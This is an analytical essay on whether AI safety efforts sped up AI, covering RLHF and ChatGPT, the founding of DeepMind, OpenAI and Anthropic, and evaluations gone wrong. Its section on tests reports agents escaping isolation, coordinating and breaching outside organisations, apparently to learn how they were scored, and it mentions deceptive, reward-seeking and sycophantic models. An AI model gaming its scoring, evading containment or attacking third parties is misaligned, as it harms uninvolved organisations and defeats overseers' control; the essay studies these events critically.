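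Critics also say that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security, which keeps them from looking for deeper solutions. Christiano replied that a company with a superficial problem would apply RLHF later or use a cruder fix. He saw no reason to think that leaving superficial problems unsolved would push anyone to find deep solutions. If he is right, the early work did little harm by making developers complacent, but it also deserves less credit for making models behave acceptably, since companies would have managed that anyway.

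Some commenters thought that RLHF made models inherently more dangerous by moving them away from predicting human text and towards behaving like agents with goals. Christiano thought this was probably false for a given level of usefulness, but he was uncertain. He noted that most of the changes they described also appear after supervised fine-tuning. One much-cited account of such changes was in fact about text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned without a reward model. Christiano worried instead that an AI selected for high reward might disempower people to get it.

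His biggest concession was to the critics who think the whole approach can't work. He wrote that if they are right, most of the benefits aren't real. He thought their arguments made it plausible that AI would learn to deceive its overseers despite simple countermeasures, but didn't justify 90% confidence in this rather than 50%. So by his own account, there is a substantial chance that the work's main benefit is much smaller than he hoped.

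### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that if the method had been an obvious commercial step, someone would have taken it sooner. He put the gap between the two products at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He added that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

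Christiano denied that the two products differed only in RLHF. GPT-3.5 was a much better model, and ChatGPT was free, easy to access and trained to talk directly to its users, while earlier versions were tools for programmers. The public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots impressed many users at about the same time, seemed to have used mainly prompts and training on role-play dialogue, though outsiders did not know whether it had also used RLHF.

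Habryka doubted that anyone could easily have written the right training conversations. Earlier chatbots had failed mainly by saying controversial things, and he thought RLHF gave developers finer control over that. Another participant said that RLHF and training on written conversations might differ little in the quality of their good answers, but much more in how often they produce terrible ones. Companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by its worst answers, so average ratings could understate RLHF's contribution.

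Schulman's later account falls between the two positions. He told Patel that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but not with one round of training on human-written answers. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. So a developer without RLHF could probably have built the product, with more trouble. Schulman is not a neutral witness, and he was answering a technical question about what was possible, not whether a company would have taken that trouble in 2022. Google had its own chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but had not turned them into a widely available product.

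Christiano also said that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good on language models without any push from the alignment team, because he was a reinforcement-learning researcher who had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman himself cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that the work would speed up commercial AI. Schulman's interest makes RLHF look nearly inevitable even without Christiano's work, but it can't be counted when estimating what would have happened if every safety-minded researcher had held back.

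### How much investment followed

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to investing about $10 billion more in AI capabilities research, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano thought this figure was unreasonable until the two worked out which total it was a fraction of.

Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google spend internally. He guessed that this total can vary by about 50% depending on conditions, and that about half of the variation depends on which products succeed. That half is a quarter of the total, or $50 billion to $125 billion, so $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it. Christiano replied that he was probably happy to agree with an increase of $10 billion on a total that large, which is 2% to 5%.

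He had at first objected that if Habryka's way of assigning credit were applied to every important event, the credit would add up to far more than the total. He later noticed a point in Habryka's favour. When many independent causes raise or lower a total, their variances add up, and each variance is the square of the cause's typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each can account for all of it, because 100 × 10² = 100². A $10 billion cause therefore explains only 1% of the variance, which leaves room for many others of the same size.

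The baseline spending figure is doubtful. One commenter calculated that if a single large company put $50 billion into AI in 2023, spending twice as much on equipment as on salaries, it would need about 55,000 people at $300,000 each, when such companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. He thought the big companies together would spend closer to $50 billion, which would change Habryka's increase to 20%.

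ChatGPT could plausibly have shifted $10 billion of investment, but later figures don't establish that it did. Stanford University's AI Index estimated corporate investment in AI at about $189 billion in 2023, roughly a fifth less than the year before, excluding companies' internal budgets. Funding for generative AI, the kind that includes chatbots, rose about eightfold to around $25 billion, but that rise includes money that GPT-4 and its rivals would have attracted without ChatGPT. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion, but newspapers had reported talks between the two companies the previous October, before ChatGPT's release.

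Rivals' reactions are easier to connect with ChatGPT. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft announced the new Bing within a day of each other, and in April Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Google had the research and staff to do this earlier, so ChatGPT probably changed its timing. Christiano argues that the public would soon have stopped underestimating AI anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Schulman's dates support him, since GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on that date without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by at most fifteen weeks.

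That argument is a much better defense of releasing ChatGPT than of RLHF. Schulman said that the first tuned versions of GPT-4 were unreliable and sometimes unhinged, even with OpenAI's whole system for following instructions, including RLHF. Without RLHF, GPT-4 might also have been a less convincing product, and the wake-up might have come even later.

### From dollars to weeks

If spending on AI grows by half every year, a 2% increase equals about two and a half weeks of ordinary growth, and a 5% increase about six weeks. Powerful AI would not necessarily arrive that much earlier, because progress also depends on people and ideas, which extra money increases only slowly. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, and a rise lasting a single year by less than one week. Overall, he estimated that powerful AI would arrive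 one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, so he guessed that each dollar counts three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. He added the rest because he thought the extra investment could attract still more, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified racing. When the UBS estimate of 100 million users appeared a few days later, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

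Christiano later added a footnote estimating his own effect. His work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 covered early language models as well as RLHF. He guessed wildly, in his own words, that it had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed AI up, but not among the top ten.

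| Estimate | Whose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $10 billion | Habryka | Extra investment in AI because of ChatGPT |
| 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano | Delay to powerful AI if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
| 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka | How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT, with some allowance for racing |
| A few days | Christiano | How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of his own work in 2017–2020 |

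The "few days" estimate is for the effect of a single researcher, while "8 to 16 weeks" is for ChatGPT, which many people built after he had left. People sometimes quote the two as rival answers to the same question. None of these figures is the effect of RLHF, which depends on how much of ChatGPT's effect RLHF accounts for. Habryka said at least half, which would mean at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a similar product was possible without RLHF, so on his view RLHF accounts for only a small share of the one to four weeks he estimated for ChatGPT.

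All these numbers are intuitions from two well-informed people, whose estimates are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. The highest estimate for ChatGPT is sixteen times the lowest, which is a small range for guesses about AI. Habryka wrote that his figure was not enormously far from Christiano's.

### What the early research had to be worth

Whether those weeks matter depends on what the world got in exchange for them. The net effect can be written as

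net effect = B − w × r

where B is the amount by which the early alignment research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, w is the number of weeks by which powerful AI arrives sooner, and r is the risk that each of those weeks adds. The work breaks even when B = w × r.

No one has measured r. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Then r is 1/52, or about 0.019 points a week. A pessimist might say the year would lower it by five points. Someone who believes strongly in the overhang argument might say an extra year raises the risk by one point. The table gives the break-even value of B in percentage points for each case.

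| Weeks sooner | A year's delay cuts risk by 1 point | A year's delay cuts risk by 5 points | A year's delay adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.77 | −0.15 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 1.54 | −0.31 |

If each year of speedup adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and early RLHF research sped AI up by four weeks, the research has to lower that risk by 0.08 points, or 8 in 10,000, to break even. With Habryka's upper figure and the pessimist's risk, it has to lower it by about one and a half points, which is a large effect for one line of research. In the last column the break-even value is negative, so the work would be worth doing even if it had no alignment benefit.

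Break-even can be estimated without a figure for r. If delay is valuable only because it gives safety researchers more time, a week of delay is worth a week of work by the whole safety field. If RLHF sped AI up by w weeks, it broke even if having it early was worth as much to safety as w extra weeks of the whole field's work. On Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT, that is one to four weeks even if RLHF accounts for all of ChatGPT's effect. On Habryka's, it is two to four months, or half that if RLHF accounts for only half of the effect.

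Christiano himself gave the best argument that the benefit was small. He had expected debate and related techniques to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later, with better models. Safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on problems that can be studied with small models. This weakens his claim about taking the basic step first, because RLHF was developed years before anyone could take the next step.

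Later experience has been mixed. In a more recent forum discussion, one participant argued that models trained on human approval have generalised to new situations better than people might have feared in 2022, even now that models reason at length before they answer. He called this a modest update of about one bit, which doubles the odds. Another participant replied with counterexamples, including the Bing chatbot and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became so flattering after an update in April 2025 that the company withdrew the update. Microsoft may not have used RLHF for Bing, so that example may not count against the method. GPT-4o does count, and it is the same kind of failure as the robot that pretended to grasp. It also gives some support to Christiano's claim that RLHF produces failures researchers can study, although ordinary users came across this one first.

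### Whether an earlier week is a worse week

The sign of r is the weakest point of the calculation. A simple version of the overhang argument divides the time until powerful AI into an early period, when models are too weak to teach safety researchers much, and a late period, when they are close to dangerous. Suppose RLHF shortened the early period by ten weeks but lengthened the late one by two, because spending rose earlier and so had less room to jump at the end. Powerful AI would then arrive eight weeks sooner. If a late week is worth five early ones to safety researchers, the gain and the loss cancel. If the late period grew by three weeks instead, the speed-up would have done more good than harm.

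Christiano's stated view is more moderate than that. If the overhang cancels most of the benefit of going slower, r is small but still positive. In his footnote, though, he called the effect of bringing a ChatGPT-style wake-up forward by a week "plausibly positive", partly because so little was being done in 2018 to reduce AI risk. Schulman similarly told Patel that he hoped for a series of releases, each a little better than the last, because holding systems back would lead to "this big buildup in potential energy".

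The argument depends on the late stretch having become longer, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. Companies can't close an overhang in spending overnight, since chip factories and power stations take years to build. If the excitement had come later, the whole build-up might simply have come later too. Spending on AI also kept rising steeply for years after ChatGPT, so the early excitement did not use up the room for rapid growth. The overhang in public perception can close within weeks, as it did after ChatGPT's release, but such a surprise is dangerous only if companies can act on it quickly, which also takes chips and power.

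One commenter rejected the premise that later weeks are better for safety work. He wrote that more advanced AI can help with alignment research, but that reckless people can use it too, and that he would trust its help less the more advanced it is. He added that it would be better still if everyone then agreed not to rush. Christiano assumes in his argument that they won't agree to this. People who think governments might halt AI development in a crisis should value an early delay more, because it leaves more time for such an agreement.

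Habryka's greatest worry about ChatGPT, apart from the weeks, was that it would bring more companies into the race. More competitors can make every remaining week more dangerous, and a calculation that multiplies weeks by a fixed r leaves this out. It needs another term:

net effect = B − w × r − D

where D is the risk added by more intense competition. If D were only 0.31 points, it would equal the harm of arriving sixteen weeks sooner at one point a year, even if powerful AI arrived no sooner at all. D could also be negative. One commenter expected Microsoft and Google to favour regulation that they could afford and smaller rivals could not, which might slow the whole industry. Habryka thought that with two such companies committed to AI, regulation would have a much harder time.

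## Safety-motivated laboratories, warnings and tests that may have backfired

People who feared AI helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the strongest AI companies today. They hoped that careful developers would reach powerful AI first, or at least set an example. But they may have started a race, or added competitors to one.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In 2011, Legg said he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. According to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped connect the company with the American investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was among the first people to treat superintelligent AI as a serious danger (Alton, *The end is nigh*).

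Nobody seems to dispute DeepMind's introduction to Thiel, but how much it changed is conjecture. According to *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because AI was an unfashionable bet, and by late 2012 he had stopped because it had become too expensive and mainstream. Few other investors may have been willing to fund DeepMind in 2010. But if AI was respectable two years later, DeepMind might have been able to raise money then. If so, the introduction gave one company a head start of about two years, and that company still ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

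That sale helped bring about OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, many of them released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a November email, which OpenAI itself has since published, he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

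The same emails show that the founders began to race within weeks of OpenAI's launch. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counteroffers and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind", and that the rival was causing him extreme mental stress. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. The emails don't show that anyone cut safeguards, and a laboratory with no product had few to cut. But they do show the founders hurrying for fear of a rival, which is one part of racing.

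In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Elon Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger from AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped recruitment.

Most of the same researchers would probably have worked on AI without OpenAI, since they had plenty of other offers. Greg Brockman, another founder, noted that one recruit had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. OpenAI's contribution was to put them together, outside Google, with people willing to bet heavily on large language models and to sell the result. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for a harm that Google alone might not have caused so early. One forum commenter defended the outcome because ten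 years earlier he had expected powerful AI to come from finance or a purely mercenary technology company, and he thought OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly better than that.

OpenAI's later conduct is hard to judge even when the motive is on record. In an October 2022 email to the board, reproduced in Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He wrote that such releases make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A critic could see this as a company protecting its position. Someone who fears a crowded race could welcome it, since fewer rivals would get funded.

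### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread over three years. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other member. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy's staff expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, not the money. They wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. They thought such organisations would be essential for making safety research respectable and for shaping policy if powerful AI came soon. They also thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if such AI came within 20 years, which proved a good forecast.

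Open Philanthropy's reasoning has a gap: its staff did not estimate how much the money might speed up AI, even though they wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. They thought general support would probably be beneficial on its own, but they questioned OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely. They also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before it was published.

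Some of the doubts were raised at the time. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) questioned the price within weeks. A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy had simply wanted to spend $30 million on AI and that no other organisation could absorb it. Hoffman replied that accepting this would mean rejecting the stated case for the partnership.

The best-informed account of what would have happened without the grant comes from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thinks OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its next fundraising and its for-profit arm, both of which came in 2019. Other early donors might also have given more. If so, the grant did not speed up OpenAI's commercial turn and may have delayed it. Moskovitz says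 he hopes the grant slowed AI down, and is quite sceptical that it sped AI up. He has an interest in the answer, both as the funder and because Altman had proposed him in 2015 as one of OpenAI's five governors.

The grant was substantial. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million was about a third of a year's spending. One of Moskovitz's critics compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of a spectacular result that attracts big investors. OpenAI later said that its non-profit had raised about $130 million in donations. Using the critic's invented odds, 130 draws give a 73% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% for the 100 draws possible without the grant. Ten percentage points is a lot of influence over the history of AI, but the grant would have had no such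 effect if other donors would have replaced the money. Moskovitz also rejected the analogy, because in his experience investors back AI laboratories on a good story and smaller milestones.

Another commenter, who thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, argued that it mattered more as an endorsement than as money, because it encouraged people from the effective altruism movement to work at OpenAI. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.) He guessed that people with such motives had sped up powerful AI by six months to three years, far more than anyone attributes to the $30 million, but he did not think the grant was the reason most of them went there. He still judged their presence good on balance because of their influence and their safety work. An opponent replied that if the speed-up was anywhere near that large, the grant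 looked even worse. They agreed on the mechanism but disagreed about how much a month of delay matters compared with a more safety-minded staff.

There is little evidence of what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky pressed the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what any board member changed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, and a forum commenter concluded that the grant had been worthwhile. Another commenter pointed out that the computation used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have about 311 times as much computing power after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be well under 0.1% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

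Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, whose members included a former Open Philanthropy analyst, Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. While the outcome was still open, one commenter thought the grant might turn out to be a major blunder or one of the best decisions ever made. Critics now cite the episode as proof that the influence was worthless. Defenders answer that Altman might not have returned, since betting markets had given him a real chance of staying out, and that having a share in such a vote was valuable beforehand. Both can be right, because the defenders are judging the grant by its prospects at the time rather than by its result.

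Karnofsky defended the decision to Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force highly debatable. He treated the grant as a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to gain a part in early decisions.

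### Anthropic and the careful developer

In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they did so because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well. One goal was to speed up safety research relative to the rest of AI. The strategic case for the company is Karnofsky's argument that a careful company at the frontier can influence its rivals.

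The company's early conduct gives this some support. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and held it back from public release until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. That September it published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its summit that November, and an independent evaluation group, now called METR, was promoting the idea. Rivals might have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

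In *Anthropic*, an early response to the company's statement, Andy Matuschak complained that the statement did not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, or explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. A friendlier reader, in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, found the worldview cogent and disagreed mainly about how likely the company was to speed up a race and how bad that would be. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, was also worried about racing. Fortune (2025) reported that after leaving he called the race a "very risky gamble". He wrote that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time".

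Anthropic did move to the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion, summarizes a critic's claim that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the critic says it never clearly acknowledged a change. The releases are public, but the impressions come from private conversations and are much harder to check. The incentives Matuschak described had become very large by the end of July 2026, when Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a single unnamed source in a Reuters report, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

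In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change arguably follows from the founding argument, because if influence depends on having some of the best models, a pause that lets rivals pull ahead gives up that influence. But the new rule restrains the company least in a close race, when restraint is most needed. If every company adopted it, evenly matched developers would never pause.

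Seven months later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. This is the clearest case so far of a rival copying Anthropic within days. By contrast, no leading company stopped after thousands of people, including prominent scientists, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause. Running a frontier company may therefore have given Amodei an audience that outsiders lacked.

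Altman's promise covered evaluators, though, not a date or a speed. He also had his own reasons to agree, since OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months earlier. Amodei was asking the industry to slow a race in which his own company was setting much of the pace. Only the promises are documented, so calling Anthropic a net benefit requires believing that the coordination will happen, that it would not have happened without the company, and that it will do more good than the competition Anthropic added does harm.

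### Warnings that attracted builders

The people who warned the public about powerful AI wanted researchers to study the danger and governments to act on it. They persuaded some researchers and an important funder. Karnofsky told Patel that in 2014 he found the argument interesting but couldn't see what anyone could do about it, whereas he knew exactly what to do about global health. He attributes somewhat more than half of his change of mind to years of thinking and to learning what safety research could achieve, and most of the rest to progress in AI. As a result, the funder became a large source of money for AI safety, and it also made the OpenAI grant.

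The warnings also reached two of OpenAI's founders. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended a book on the subject by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Three months later he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk. In April 2016 a reporter asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical". Musk wrote that AI called for caution and that no one company or person should control it, and said "That is why we created OpenAI."

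Altman has gone further and given Yudkowsky much of the credit. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduces his post of 3 February 2023, which said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had got many people interested, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Altman was answering a man who publicly accused him of endangering everyone, so he had reason to exaggerate. His private emails of 2015 are better evidence because he wrote them long before that quarrel. They confirm that fear of the wrong people building AI moved him, but not that it was decisive. Hagey also notes that Yudkowsky at first advocated hastening superintelligence, so some of the early interest he aroused may owe more to his hopes than to his warnings.

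A safety mission also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. Altman reported that the new staff were cheerful about DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Warnings about AI had made working on it at the right company look like a moral cause.

However, AI was already attracting money for other reasons. Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. The warnings may have affected who built AI, and what those people said they were doing, more than how much of it got built. If so, whether the warnings helped or did harm depends on whether the founders they inspired have been more careful than the people who would otherwise have taken their places, and nobody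 knows who those people would have been.

Even if the warnings brought safety research forward by more than they brought powerful AI forward, they could have either increased or reduced the total amount of safety research done before powerful AI arrives. Suppose they brought safety research forward by three years and powerful AI forward by six months. If the early field had 50 researchers and the field just before powerful AI has 1,000, the warnings gained 150 researcher-years at the start and lost 500 at the end. There could still be a net gain if the field would have stayed much smaller without the warnings. If the early start accounts for 400 of the 1,000 researchers, one year of their work more than makes up the difference of 350 researcher-years.

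### Tests that escaped

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. In a cyber-security test, an AI agent might try to break into a mock network, often with its usual refusals switched off, so that the developer learns what a criminal could do with it. The results help the company decide which safeguards the model needs and give governments stronger evidence than the company's word. An informative test has to elicit the behaviour people fear, so its safety depends on isolating the agents from the outside world.

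In July 2026 that isolation failed when agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

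The documented direct harm fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part. What would have happened without the tests depends on why the agents attacked. If they were pursuing a score any way they could, a similar agent might have done the same in ordinary use, perhaps later and with more at stake, and the test only revealed the problem earlier. If they attacked because their task was to hack and their refusals had been turned off, few ordinary customers would have seen such behaviour, and the test caused the harm it was meant to prevent. METR's finding about the scoring supports the first explanation but can't rule out the second, because these agents were in a hacking test.

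The companies reacted by slowing some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment and a longer hold on the largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber-security evaluations. Halting the evaluations may have been prudent, but it also temporarily deprived people of the information they provide. In September, after agents again got round its restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

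Officials also acted, though not always because of the break-ins. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it was not a response to it. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and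 no court can enforce it.

The industry's reaction to the intrusions may have been good or bad overall, so it can't be assumed to outweigh the harm they did. Suppose, as before, that a year's delay to powerful AI would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A two-week delay would then cut it by about 0.04 points, and only if rivals also waited. Now suppose that a binding law would also cut the risk by one point, and that signing a voluntary accord made such a law slightly less likely. If the accord lowered the law's chances by five percentage points, it added 0.05 points of risk and the reaction did harm overall. If it lowered them by two, it added only 0.02 and the reaction helped. No one can estimate the accord's effect precisely enough to distinguish these cases, and the accord might even have made a law more likely by accustoming companies to auditors.

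If a test is credited with the reaction to its failure, the most careless test could look like the most valuable one, because a bigger accident would probably provoke a stronger response. A badly isolated test should be compared with a well-isolated one that found the same behaviour. The well-isolated test might have persuaded fewer people, but it would have harmed nobody outside the company.

### What a case history cannot show

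Nobody can observe how the 2020s would have gone if OpenAI had never been founded or Google had never bought DeepMind. Historians often get round this problem by comparing many similar cases, but here the cases are few and each one helped to cause the next. Fear of DeepMind drove OpenAI's founders, and OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so an error about how much difference DeepMind's founding made also affects estimates for the other two. The people who know most about the alternatives, such as Moskovitz, Altman and Karnofsky, also have the most at stake in the answer, and some relevant facts may never come out. One commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the grant had led to good changes at OpenAI, which confidentiality agreements kept her from describing.

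The cases are also famous because their results were striking. People remember that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor because DeepMind became a major AI lab, and nobody keeps a list of introductions that led nowhere. Most evaluations end without a break-in and attract no reporters. Suppose that of 1,000 safety projects, 20 do serious harm, 20 do serious good and the rest do almost nothing. If every harmful project leaves behind a visible company or accident, but 15 of the good ones prevent something without anyone noticing, the visible record contains 20 harms and 5 successes. An observer would conclude that 80% of influential projects backfire, when the true figure is 50%. The bias can also run the other way, since organisations that need donors prefer to publicise what went well.

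A fairer sample would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as every grant a funder made in a given year. Open Philanthropy did part of this in 2017 by writing down what it would ask before renewing its grant to OpenAI, including whether OpenAI seemed "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk. Even with such a list, someone would have to guess what would have happened without each grant.

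## Models in which safer technology increases racing and risk

In several formal models, safer technology makes a disaster more likely. Economists and political scientists specify what each developer wants, what it can do and how likely each choice is to end in disaster. They work out how the developers would respond to one another, then make the technology safer and work it out again. The first result serves as a control for the second, which case histories lack.

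### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early and much-cited model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

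The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at

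s = µ / (en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

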